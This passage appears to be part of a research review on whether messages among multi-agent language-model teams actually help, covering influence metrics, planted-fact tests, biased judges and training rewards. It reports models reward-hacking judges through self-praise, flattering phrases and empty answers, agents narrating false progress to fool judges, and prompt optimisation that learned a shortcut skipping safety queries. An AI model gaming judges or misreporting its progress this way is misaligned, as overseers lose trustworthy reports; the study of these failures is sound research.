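| StrategyQA (common sense) | −0.096 | 0.067 | −1.50 | −18.61 |

The strongest correlation, 0.123, would account for only about 1.5% of the variation in accuracy. So and colleagues conclude that a correct answer is weak evidence that a team worked as intended. But the correlations would also be weak if the measures failed to capture teamwork, and there are reasons to doubt Connection Significance in particular.

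Text similarity can't distinguish influence from agreement. Two agents that solve an equation independently will write similar solutions, and the measure will count the first solution as an influence on the second. The weights also barely respond to similarity, because cosine similarities cover a narrow range. For example, an agent might receive two messages and produce an output with a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.5 to its role. The messages together receive 39% of the weight if each has a similarity of 0.2 to the output, and 53% if each has a similarity of 0.8.

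The sign of the score therefore depends almost entirely on the judge. In this example, the agent scores between 0.39 and 0.53 if the judge approves of both messages and between −0.39 and −0.53 if it rejects both. Under the formula, the judge receives only the question, the receiver's role and the message. Without the receiver's output, it can assess whether the message looks useful but not whether the agent used it. A judge that favours cooperative wording would give higher scores to messages worded that way.

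The results also change with the model. Teams tuned on MuSiQue had positive Connection Significance in all six subjects with GPT-oss-20B, but negative scores in all six with Qwen3-30B.

Role Alignment has a different weakness in that it penalises successful discussion as well as mindless copying. If agents start with different answers and then persuade one another of the right one, their outputs become similar and their score falls.

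Exchanging links and roles gives better evidence because it tests the effect of changing the system. Foreign roles lowered scores by 8.6 to 18.6 points. Foreign links lowered them by at most 5.4 points, on MuSiQue, where a question requires facts from several documents, and by an average of 0.4 points on the other five datasets. This is what one would expect if links matter most when agents have information to combine.

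Agents with foreign links still receive messages, but from different teammates, so this isn't a full message ablation. The small losses show that it hardly matters who writes to whom in these teams, but they don't show whether the agents would do as well without messages.

### Following one fact through a team

Another approach is to plant something recognisable in one agent's input and look for it downstream. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) does this with 900 tasks from software engineering, server operations and data engineering. The planted item wouldn't normally appear by itself, so finding it downstream is good evidence that a message carried it there, whereas text similarity doesn't give that assurance.

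In one of their tests, an agent receives a unique identifier, such as the name of a data source, which its teammates need to pass on exactly. The score is the deepest stage of the team that the identifier reaches, divided by the number of stages. It averaged 94.0% for Qwen-3.5-35B, 80.3% for GPT-4.1 mini and 62.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. A program finds the identifier by exact matching, without a judge. These scores show that the agents passed information along, which satisfies only the weaker sense of "used".

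A second test plants a false statement instead, and a judge marks whether each later response endorses it or relies on it. The judge found this influence in 17.7% of responses from GPT-4.1 mini, 20.7% from Qwen and 40.3% from Llama. In a separate trial with Llama, more plausible false statements had more influence. Agents therefore don't always ignore each other's messages, even though the coding agent overlooked its partner's correct default. Because false messages can also influence their receivers, influence is a poor guide to a message's value, and an experimenter who wants to reward useful messages has to measure the result as well.

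The arrangement of the team explained between 7% and 40% of the variation in the score for whether the identifier arrived, about as much as the choice of model. The identifier was lost much more often where several agents fed into one than in a simple chain. An agent that has to combine competing inputs tends to drop a requirement that appears in only one of them. In the paper's opening example, one agent passes on a verified software image for a server, and a second agent specifies a different image. The third then produces a complete configuration file that omits the verified image, an error that checking only for a valid file would miss.

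This is some of the best evidence for the system-design view, because the senders sent the information and the system lost it when merging their messages. However, Mazumder and colleagues wrote each task to suit a particular arrangement, so the comparisons may partly reflect differences between tasks even when they hold the field and complexity constant. All four models are also small or inexpensive, and stronger models might lose less information.

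### Which messages had effects

In the coding experiments, the messages that most plausibly helped specified something for the partner to do or leave alone. Khatua and colleagues found three such patterns in successful runs that were largely absent from failed ones. Some pairs divided the roles, with one agent taking all of a shared component and the other promising to stay out of it. Some divided the files by line number. Others negotiated. For example, one agent laid out two complete ways to split the work and asked its partner to choose.

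The partner's reply seems to have helped these exchanges work. In one run, an agent claimed lines 68 to 84 of a file, and its partner replied that it would not edit those lines and would insert its own code after them. The reply repeated the boundary, but it also gave the first agent the kind of evidence of understanding that Clark and Brennan describe.

The researchers noticed mutual confirmation by reading successful runs. Such patterns were rare, and nobody reran the tasks with the confirming replies removed. Pairs with an easy boundary to agree on may have confirmed it more often, and may have succeeded because the boundary was easy. Conflicts fell when agents could send messages, which shows that messages of this general kind can change where agents edit, but not whether the confirming reply contributed.

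A message can also be a test that the partner must run. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 agents that worked one after the other, with the second starting from the first one's finished code. In one version, the first agent also left a short program that tested its feature, and the second agent's changes had to pass that test. With this addition, the agents solved 8 of 14 pairs of closely linked features, up from 5. In all three new successes, the first agent's feature had previously failed but now worked.

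The gain appeared only where second agents had often broken the first agent's work. On two other sets, of 14 and 10 pairs, the team with checks solved one fewer pair. The samples are tiny, with a single run per pair, and an apparent gain from another change in the same project disappeared when the researchers increased the sample from 10 pairs to 20. The first agent also had to run its own check before finishing, so it may have corrected mistakes that had nothing to do with its partner. Giving the check to the first agent but hiding it from the second would test whether the gain depends on the second agent seeing it.

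Shared records had a clearer effect. CooperBench removed parts of the lead-and-member arrangement one at a time. The full team solved 31 of 50 tasks. It solved 15 of 46 without the scratchpad, a drop too large to attribute to chance, and 20 of 48 without the task list, where the effect is less certain. At least some of what the agents recorded must have mattered, though removing a whole channel doesn't show which entries they relied on.

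The arrangement also included a coordination protocol, and removing it is the closest any of the experiments comes to removing teamwork for show while keeping the rest. Under the protocol, the lead spent turns reminding the member to mark items on the task list as done. Without it, the team solved 403 of 651 tasks, compared with 390 of 636 with it, and finished a typical task 17 seconds sooner. The reminders may well have led the member to update the list, but they had no measurable effect on whether the software worked.

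## Whether judges score cooperative wording higher and training exploits it

The reminders in CooperBench's protocol produced an orderly record of teamwork without improving the software. A judge might still give credit for such a record, and training on that judge's scores could then make the reminders more common. Some of the experiments described here change the wording of a finished run and compare the verdicts, and others train a single model against a judge with known weaknesses. None trains a team on a judge's coordination score and counts its empty messages before and after.

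### How MultiAgentBench scores coordination

Zhu and colleagues built a scoring scheme that might reward empty messages. Their communication rubric has five criteria: whether agents used task results in their decisions, whether messages were clear, whether they suited the agents' social relationships and, separately, their profiles, and whether the communication helped the task. A message that politely restates the plan can meet the criteria for clarity, relationships and profiles. None of the criteria cover whether the receiver already knew the content or what the receiver did next.

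The communication judge also receives the task results, so it could mark down a team that talks well but builds nothing. The published scores suggest that it doesn't do this reliably. The table shows the communication and task scores, each out of 100, for two of the six scenarios. Fixed rules determine the task score in both.

| Model | Minecraft: coordination | Minecraft: task | Coding: coordination | Coding: task |
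|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.00 | 0.21 | 67.18 | 62.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.00 | 9.15 | 74.40 | 56.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.60 | 5.05 | 76.20 | 55.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.50 | 33.60 | 66.30 | 65.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.40 | 6.12 | 67.24 | 59.90 |

In Minecraft, the team with the highest coordination score placed almost no blocks correctly. Zhu and colleagues traced this to the team's function calls. Fewer than half of them would run, while nearly all of the calls from the two GPT models would. The team's agents may have planned sensibly but failed to carry out their plans, so the high score may be a fair judgement of their planning. If the score had been used as a reward, however, it would have favoured the least successful of the five teams.

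In the coding scenario, ranking the five models by coordination score exactly reverses their ranking by task score. This could be luck, since unrelated rankings of five models would produce at least one exact reversal across six scenarios about 5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless call the coordination score a good indicator of task success because one model leads on both scores in three scenarios. Their table shows this in only two, bargaining and the party game Werewolf, and in bargaining a language model graded both the task and the coordination.

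When the researchers compared ways of planning, a group discussion among several agents received the lowest scores on every measure, including coordination, which counts against the idea that the judge simply gives talk higher scores. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of wording, because teams built on different models also do different work.

The researchers checked the judge against people only in Werewolf. Six annotators rated 60 tasks, two per task, using the same instructions and inputs as the judge. The average communication scores were close for most models, although the largest gap was 0.61 points out of 5 (for GPT-4o mini), not 0.38 as stated in the text. This agreement means that the judge applies the rubric much as people do. But the annotators had only the information the judge had, so they were no better able to tell whether a message had made a difference.

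Even the researchers' examples are hard to classify as good or bad communication. In one conversation, two research agents take turns endorsing and rephrasing a proposal about tensor decomposition, a mathematical technique for compressing data. The researchers caption it as good communication with insightful views, but in their analysis of bad communication they criticise what is evidently the same exchange for repetition and for failing to assign tasks. This may be an editing mistake, but it is an easy one to make when a transcript consists of fluent agreement.

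*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* recommends measuring message redundancy separately from task success, which would address the repetition directly. The survey also mentions LatentMAS, a system whose agents collaborate without messages in ordinary language. The rule that a run without communication scores zero would presumably give such a team no credit for communicating, however well it worked.

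### The same actions with different narration

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests the effect of wording alone, using single agents that carry out tasks on websites. The researchers had a model rewrite the agent's stated reasoning at each step of 800 finished runs, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. Nine judges then decided whether each run had succeeded. The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of failed runs that a judge accepted as successes.

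Style changes that added no new claims typically raised that rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. Rewrites that claimed progress the agent hadn't made had a larger effect, 20 to 30 points for two of the judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Reasoning rewritten to sound slow and careful had a relatively small effect. Judges with stronger visual reasoning were less affected, probably because they relied more on the screenshots.

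An earlier trial in the same work let the agents adopt the style themselves. Two versions of a browser agent, one told to report problems plainly and the other told to sound confident, attempted 50 tasks and succeeded about equally often. Two judges overestimated the confident version's success rate by roughly 20 points. The rewriting experiment gives cleaner evidence, because instructions about style can also change what an agent does.

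The style-only rewrites most closely resemble empty coordination messages because they make a run sound better without adding information. False claims of progress differ because a partner may act on them.

If the judge's verdict served as a reward of 1 or 0, failed runs in the favoured style would receive an average of 0.05 to 0.10 more reward. The effect on a coordination score could be larger or smaller. These judges had to decide whether a task was done, which tone has no bearing on, whereas tone is part of what a judge of communication grades. The rewritten text was also one agent's own reasoning, which no other agent had to read.

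The corresponding test for a team would take little effort. A researcher could take finished runs, add acknowledgements and progress reports that leave every edit unchanged, and have the judge score both versions. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses a related method to measure how reliable judges are. It damages a copy of a correct run in a known way and checks whether the judge still prefers the original. If the damage were padding, the difference in scores would directly measure the judge's preference for empty messages.

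### Length, tone and the evidence a judge receives

*BabelJudge* lists biases in how judges compare agents' work, including a preference for longer runs whether or not the extra steps add anything. Wang and colleagues collect reports of models that were trained on rubrics and exploited judges through length, self-praise or a flattering tone. These reports show that the biases matter in practice, but they concern answers to users, and a bias towards long answers may not carry over to many short messages.

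On some tasks, a preference for length would seriously mislead a judge. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *AJ-Bench*, a test set for judges, that failed runs on desktop software typically take more steps than successful ones. They included long successes and short failures so that a judge couldn't infer the outcome from length. A coordination test would need the same precaution, because a struggling team may well write more.

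A judge might also favour agents built on a related model. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *BAITBENCH*, which used Claude and GPT judges to detect cheating in machine-learning tasks. They found no significant leniency by either judge towards its own model family, and the two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. Both judges had the agent's code, its logs and its recomputed scores on data the agent had never seen, and this evidence about the outcome left less room for bias.

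Withholding evidence from a judge doesn't always make it generous. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a judge that received only a customer's goal and the agent's final answer. Although its prompt included a warning that an answer it couldn't verify wasn't necessarily faulty, the judge wrongly flagged about 33% of sound runs. Such false alarms can lead to the needless narration that Lang and colleagues predict.

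The alternative is a judge that can gather its own evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a system as one that runs explicit checks and uses the results to reach its verdict. The judge starts with the record of the run and chooses a check, such as opening a file or querying the workspace. It adds the result to its evidence and chooses the next check, then gives its verdict when it stops.

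Shi and colleagues measured what this adds on 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs involving web searches, files and databases, and office software. For the files, databases and software, they replayed each agent's actions so that the judge could inspect the final state. Their measure, F1, combines precision (the share of runs the judge accepts that were successes) and recall (the share of successes it accepts):

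F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Judges that could inspect the environment scored 0.72 on average, 0.13 more than judges that could only read. That is a substantial gain, but they still made many errors, even though deciding whether a run succeeded or failed is simpler than judging coordination.

Access to the workspace also doesn't establish why an agent acted. In the `save_table` example, a judge with that access could see whether agent B moved its edit, but not whether it did so because of agent A's warning.

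### Which weaknesses training finds

Lyu and colleagues tested whether auditing a judge before training could predict which of its weaknesses a model would find. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on maths problems with the judge's verdict as the only reward. A separate program checked the answers, but its results didn't affect the reward. The audit covered 14 kinds of empty answer, including bare symbols and unsupported claims of correctness.

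The prediction rests on exposure, scaled here to the 256 responses in each training step:

exposure = 256 × p × a,

where p is the starting model's production rate and a is the judge's acceptance rate. An answer that makes up 2% of responses and wins acceptance 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that makes up 4% but wins acceptance only 15% of the time has about 1.5. In the 36 main runs, which used seven judges, no kind of answer with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

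Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. Exposure correctly identified the first weakness exploited in all 12, compared with 6 for the acceptance rate alone and 2 for the production rate alone. In six further runs, the researchers set up pairs of empty answers so that exposure and one of these rates pointed to different answers, and exposure was correct in all six.

The advantage was smaller for predicting whether a given weakness would be exploited at all. In the 24 core runs, exposure ranked an exploited kind of answer above an unexploited one in 97.4% of comparisons, compared with 93.7% for the acceptance rate alone. The judge's ordinary accuracy did so in only 37.9%, which is below the 50% expected by chance. A developer therefore learns little about how well a judge will resist exploitation in training from its accuracy on normal answers.

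These results depend on empty answers that the researchers planted in the model's earlier training. Planted answers made up about a quarter of the examples for most runs and 3% to 3.8% for the six later ones. The original model had produced only 19 such answers in 174,760 responses. The runs without planted answers showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which weakness comes to dominate once a model already produces several, but not how often that situation arises without planting.

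### A judge with a known bias

Wang and colleagues come closer to the case of empty messages, because the text their judge favoured could accompany a good answer. They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks, one of detailed instructions (VerInstruct) and one of health questions (HealthBench). An ordinary judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge checked for one favoured feature, and the reward was

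reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the feature was present and 0 otherwise. The favoured features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases that bless the reader, and praise of the answer itself. Because the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see whether a rising reward came from better answers or from the bonus.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. The reward kept climbing while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. The researchers dated the onset to the step where the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed a threshold. They also measured how closely the feature went with good answers during the first 60 steps, using an odds ratio:

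odds ratio = (odds of the feature in good answers) / (odds of the feature in other answers).

A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. The last column gives the trained model's score on a separate test of the same skill.

| Tasks and favoured feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
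| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The untrained model scored 31.7 on the instruction test and 42.8 on the health test. Training with the ordinary judge and no bonus raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4, and every hacked model scored lower than that. Self-praise left the model clearly worse on both tests than before training. The other two features left it slightly better on health questions, so a developer who compared the model only with its starting point might not notice that hacking had removed part of the benefit of training.

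The ordinary score also comes from a judge, so the reward gap measures only exploitation of the added bias, not of any bias the ordinary judge already had. The separate tests provide a check that doesn't depend on that score.

Blessing phrases and self-praise are the features most like team courtesies and congratulatory status reports. The model exploited blessing phrases within 68 steps on health questions, where a kind word to a patient is natural, but never on the instruction tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that such phrases were too rare on those tasks for the model to discover the bonus. Agents that already thank each other would use such phrases often enough to discover it.

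The researchers also built an agent to find the onset from training logs alone. It received the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, proposed a shortcut that might explain the change, and narrowed down when that shortcut began to spread. In five of the six hacked runs, the best version's estimate was within 16 steps of the reference onset. In the run with the fixed format, its estimate was 82 steps late but still fell within the reference range because the shortcut spread so gradually.

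Two monitors that examined each training step in isolation missed the hacking in three runs, even though one of them could see the scores. Detection seems to depend on comparing steps over time. A steady rise in acknowledgements over several hundred steps would stand out, even if each one looks harmless in a team's transcript. The rise alone wouldn't prove hacking, so the detector would also need message ablations or at least the partners' later actions.

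### How far single-model results carry over to teams

Wang and colleagues' results support one step of the argument fairly directly. When a judge consistently rewards a harmless-looking feature that a model can easily produce, training with Group Relative Policy Optimization can multiply that feature while quality stops improving. The same algorithm is used to train teams on a shared score, so there is no obvious reason why their messages would be exempt.

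The speed and size of the effect don't carry over. The 0.5 bonus was apparently about half the range of the ordinary score, and several times the average effect of the style-only rewrites in *Gaming the Judge*. The researchers also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The 0.3 bonus delayed hacking, though features that went with good answers still appeared sooner than the others. Even 0.3 is large compared with an average preference of 0.05 to 0.10.

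Frequency could make up for a weak preference. Lyu and colleagues give a refinement of exposure that takes account of how often the judge accepts the starting model's other answers:

expected pull = p × (a − q) / √(q × (1 − q)),

where q is the judge's overall acceptance rate. Suppose that a judge accepts 20% of responses and that an empty answer, found in 2% of them, wins acceptance 60% of the time. Its pull is 0.02. Now suppose that half of a team's runs contain cooperative wording, and that the judge accepts 27.5% of those runs and 20% of the rest. The overall rate is 23.75%, and the pull of the wording is about 0.044, more than twice as strong. The second case is an extrapolation, because the researchers tested the formula only on empty maths answers. But it suggests that a common courtesy with a small bonus could be easier for training to find than a rare trick with a large one.

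These experiments lack two features of teams. A blessing phrase at the end of a health answer affects only the judge, while an acknowledgement between teammates enters the partner's next prompt and may draw another in reply. The habit could therefore spread faster, or it could damage the work enough to lower the reward. A team's score also covers the actions of several agents over many steps, so larger differences may obscure the effect of a few polite words. Li and colleagues' coached teams don't settle the matter, because their coach didn't score coordination separately.

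Both training studies used small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion weights. Larger models might find subtler ways to exploit the judge, or they might do the task well enough that more of their score depends on real work.

### Whether better judges or rubrics close the gap

Some evidence suggests that these are faults of weak judges. Lyu and colleagues tested xVerify, a judge with only half a billion weights that was trained specifically to check answers. It accepted each of the 14 kinds of empty answer on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model trained against it learned to exploit it.

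A judge's size was generally a poor predictor of how often it accepted empty answers. Qwen3.6-35B, about 70 times larger, accepted one meaningless string on 84.7% of problems, while the newer Qwen3.8-27B accepted hardly any of the empty answers.

Ordinary accuracy was no better a guide to how easily a judge could be exploited. Of two related judges in the study, models learned to exploit the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in only one run. The specialised checker also had an advantage over a coordination judge because it could compare each answer with a correct one, whereas no reference answer states which messages a team should have sent.

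Warning judges not to trust an agent's reasoning helps to some extent. In *Gaming the Judge*, false claims of progress increased judges' false positives, and a prompt with this warning made the increase smaller. It fell from 7.5 points to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B. A rubric listing each task's key requirements also helped some judges, but less consistently.

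A coordination rubric could be stricter than the one Zhu and colleagues used. It could require the judge to name the later action that depended on each message it credits, and to give no credit for plans that repeat the assignment. A judge using this rubric should reject all six messages in transcript P if it can see the partner's edits. Wang and colleagues mention two related fixes from other work, changing the rubric during training and explicitly penalizing unwanted features, and consider both helpful.

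Agents could still adapt to the new rubric. If it gives credit for a visible link between a message and a later action, an agent can earn that credit by writing that it is following its partner's suggestion when it would have made the same edit anyway. Lyu and colleagues saw a simple form of this adaptation when they used a rule to block one kind of empty answer. In the two runs where they blocked the kind that had previously won, the model switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

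*Gaming the Judge* also found that making judges more resistant to misleading narration often lowered their recall, so they rejected more runs that had succeeded. In a team, a judge with the same flaw would refuse credit for a brief confirmation that a partner was waiting for, such as B's reply in transcript Q. Training on that judge could suppress useful messages along with empty ones.

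## Whether other rewards remove the messages

If judged rewards cause performative coordination, training the team on a different reward should reduce it. The obvious substitute is an outcome reward, which gives no credit for a well-worded plan. But an outcome reward gives an agent little reason to contribute when its partner can earn the reward alone.

### A partner that stops contributing

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of agents that solve maths problems. The agents take turns, with a planner proposing what to do next and a solver carrying out the steps. Both are the same model with different instructions. The training method, ReMA, checks only the final answer and applies the same advantage to every turn by either agent.

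In one published run, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner overlooked the second E and calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The solver replied with a blank message, the planner declared the problem finished, and the solver repeated 2,520. In other runs the solver copied or summarised what the planner had just written. A summary that only repeats the planner's message is usually performative coordination, but a blank reply is not.

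Zhang and colleagues measured how much each agent contributed by stopping the model from attending to one step of the conversation and comparing its predictions for the next step with its normal ones. If hiding a step changes nothing, the step had no influence. This form of message ablation takes little compute and needs no rerun, but it measures influence only on the next step.

Before training, the two agents influenced each other substantially, and the pair solved 75.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 problems. After training, the solver had much less influence than the planner, and the pair solved 74.4%. Prompting the trained agents not to give trivial replies narrowed the gap in influence and raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the solver still had less influence than before training.

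The accuracies differ by only three to six problems, so they are weak evidence about harm. Training raised the pair's average across seven maths tests from 50.2% to 52.0%, but a single agent trained on the same kind of reward reached 55.1%. The change in influence is the more important finding, because it shows that trivial contributions can become more common without a judge. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the trivial contributions were blank replies and how many were summaries.

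### Credit for an idle agent

A shared reward can't distinguish an agent that solved the problem from one that did nothing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* points out that silent or nearly silent agents get the same credit as the rest of the team.

The same holds for single messages. Suppose a team attempts a task eight times and succeeds four times, so every turn in a successful run has an advantage of +1 and every turn in a failed run has −1. By chance, one agent thanks the other in three of the successful runs and one of the failed ones. The advantages of these thank-you messages sum to 3 − 1 = +2, so the update makes them more probable even though they had no effect on whether the runs succeeded.

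Another group of runs could just as easily push the other way. If a message makes no difference, these pushes cancel out over many groups. An outcome reward therefore neither removes empty messages nor systematically favours them, as a judge that rewards courtesy would. Something else must explain why the solver's influence kept falling.

Zhang and colleagues blame a detail of the training objective. To avoid favouring long conversations, ReMA divides each run's contribution by its number of turns, so that

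update from one turn = (1 / number of turns) × (advantage × direction that makes the turn more probable).

If a two-turn run and a six-turn run both succeed, each turn of the short run gets three times the weight. Runs with an idle solver had fewer turns during the first 20 training steps, so they would get more reinforcement for the same result.

This explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that when both runs fail, the division penalises the shorter one more, because it puts a larger weight on a negative advantage. They argue the opposite, that training penalises the shorter run less. If short and long runs succeed equally often, the extra reward and the extra penalty cancel on average, so the division can only magnify an advantage that short runs already have.

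Idle runs may have had such an advantage. Zhang and colleagues cite Laban and colleagues' finding that models do worse when they receive a task piece by piece, because they commit too early and fail to recover. If further exchanges between the planner and solver tend to introduce errors, an outcome reward should teach the solver to keep quiet. Nobody has tested this explanation on these agents.

### Paying for influence

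The remedy, called Dr. MAMR, drops the division and adds a bonus for influence, in essence

influence of a step = log P(next step, given the whole history) − log P(next step, given the history without that step).

If a solver's next step has a probability of 0.2 with the planner's message and 0.05 without it, the message has an influence of ln 4, or about 1.39. The published formula subtracts in the other order, which would penalise influence and is presumably a misprint. The method averages influence over steps from different runs that express nearly the same idea, so the result depends less on wording. The solver can also discard its earlier work and start again. It earns a bonus if hiding that work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. Each bonus has a weight of 0.1, and the outcome has a weight of 1.

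The table gives average accuracy on the seven maths tests for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

| Model size | Single agent, trained | Pair, untrained | Pair, shared outcome reward | Pair, Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 45.7% | 30.6% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 50.2% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

Leaving out the influence bonus lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on all four tests that Zhang and colleagues checked, by 1.8 to 10 points. Two of those tests are small, so the exact sizes of the drops mean little.

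But the bonus can also reward courtesies. A thank-you makes "you're welcome" far more likely, so this measure would credit the thank-you. Even the published example of the repaired team on the "ELLIPSE" problem includes a courtesy. The planner asks which letters repeat, and the solver finds both pairs and calculates 1,260. That exchange is real teamwork, but the planner then replies "Great job walking through the calculation!" and repeats the solver's points, which gives the solver nothing new.

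Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring every turn with a model trained to grade steps of mathematical reasoning. Training collapsed within 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking but publish no examples of the hacked messages. Instead of adding the score to the reward, their formula adds it to a factor that corrects for changes in the model since it produced the run. The collapse may therefore have a purely technical cause.

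Other methods reward each agent for the difference it makes to the team's result. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's result with the result when one agent is missing. If a pair solves 60% of its tasks and one agent alone solves 58%, the other agent earns credit for only two percentage points. The method often improved pairs of agents on maths problems, though the gains varied between models and datasets. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) adds a bonus based on Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over the teams it could join. The survey expresses doubt that this approach remains practical with a hundred agents or more.

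Such credit still lumps together everything an agent sends. If an agent sends one vital fact and nine greetings, the greetings are rewarded along with the fact. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) defines the value of a single message as the expected reward after that message minus the expected reward before the agent chose what to send. It warns against using silence as the baseline instead, because that adds the same amount to the value of every message the agent could have sent at that moment. Their ranking stays correct, but comparisons between agents or between moments are distorted.

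### Paying for information

Training can also directly reward messages that tell a partner something. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CoSIR. In its task, two to four agents must pick the best of four options. Each option is rated −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes, and the best option is the one with the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the ratings.

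For every agent, a program works out which complete tables fit the ratings that the agent has seen, and from these the probability that each option is best. The team's surprisal is

Φ = −Σ log₂ P_i(correct option), summed over all agents i,

and a message earns the amount by which it lowers Φ. Suppose a rating raises one partner's probability for the correct option from 0.25 to 0.5. The partner's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message earns 1 bit, which is ln 2 or about 0.69 in natural logarithms. An acknowledgement contains no rating and leaves every probability where it was, so it earns 0.

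The training reward also requires that a rating be true and that the sender have seen it or received it from a partner, so a made-up rating that happens to be true earns nothing. The reward subtracts 0.01 for each reported rating to discourage repetition. In the game, a listener misses 30% of ordinary messages, so the program multiplies the information value by 0.7. A rating worth one bit to each of two partners therefore earns 0.7 × 2 − 0.01 = 1.39.

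The probabilities describe what an ideal reader could conclude, so an agent can earn the full reward for a fact that its partner ignores. To encourage agents to use the facts they receive, CoSIR separately rewards each agent's private choice and its arithmetic with the ratings it has. The gap between reward and actual use is larger for questions, because the program rewards a question without waiting for a reply. That reward is the value of a truthful answer, reduced if the partner may not get another turn.

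Chen and colleagues trained three small models on this game and tested them on seven different tasks. They compared the trained models with the untrained ones and with two prompting methods. In Theory of Mind prompting, an agent privately describes its teammates' beliefs before writing to them. In TalkHier, it drafts a message, gets feedback and revises. The fourth comparison was with models trained on the same game but rewarded only for the team's final result. The table shows the average of the seven task scores.

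| Model | Untrained | Theory of Mind | TalkHier | Outcome reward | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 26.9 | 29.1 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR beat the untrained model on every task, though some gains were below one point. Its lead over the outcome reward may be partly due to the amount of feedback, since CoSIR scores 16 candidate messages at every turn, while the outcome reward applies only to the conversation that took place.

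The trained agents shared more information. On HiddenBench, where each agent holds private facts that bear on a group decision, Qwen3-8B agents stated 74.3% of those facts after training, up from 68.5%. In one counting task, four agents held 16 words between them and had to count the occurrences of "delta". The untrained team answered 18, which is more than the number of words. In the trained team, one agent listed its words beside a wrong count, and a partner corrected the count and reached the right total of 5.

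Training with CoSIR didn't make the conversations less repetitive. A model that applied the MAST labels found repeated steps in 85.6% of conversations after training, compared with 85.1% before. The share in which agents ignored a partner's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. The training game gives agents some reason to repeat themselves, since a partner may have missed the first message. It penalizes a repeated rating by 0.01 but doesn't penalize courtesies such as a thank-you, so CoSIR gives agents a reason to share facts but no reason to leave out the courtesies.

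The method also depends on a small closed world, because the program must know the correct option and list every table that fits the evidence. Neither is possible when two agents are writing software, where the program can't calculate how a warning about line 40 changes the chance that the merge succeeds. CoSIR gets around this by training agents on the game and relying on their habits to carry over, which they did to some extent.

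### When a better result means less communication

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) separates three steps that a final score combines: acquiring information, sending it and using it. In the game, each of two agents must choose an option for its own case. One option is unsafe, and only the partner can find out which. To do so, the partner must make a query, which deducts 0.10, and give up a task of its own worth 0.35. It can then post a warning. A correct choice is worth 0.15, and success by both agents adds another 0.50. If both agents query, warn and choose correctly, the team scores 0.55, compared with 0.35 if both do only their own task.

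| Model | Queried | Information reached the partner | Both chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 59.0% | 52.7% | 27.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1% | 51.1% | 22.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.8% | 9.2% | 0% |

Gemma-2-2B would score as one of the better teammates under a reward for queries alone, even though it mostly failed to pass on the information it paid for. Muse did pass its information on, but its teams still usually failed.

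Malenfant then optimised the agents' prompts for the game's score using GEPA, a procedure in which a model reviews its own scored runs and rewrites its instructions. Muse's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. All three optimised prompts told the agent to take the option with the second-highest visible value without asking anyone. This shortcut works because, in the standard version of the game, the option with the highest visible value is always the unsafe one.

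When Malenfant removed this pattern but kept the optimised prompts, Muse's success rate fell to 12.5%. With its original prompt, Muse had a success rate of 89.1% in the changed game and queried in 86.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 also reached 100% with each of three optimised prompts before the change. With two of them it relied on the shortcut and failed in the same way once the pattern was removed. With the third it kept querying and stayed at 100%.

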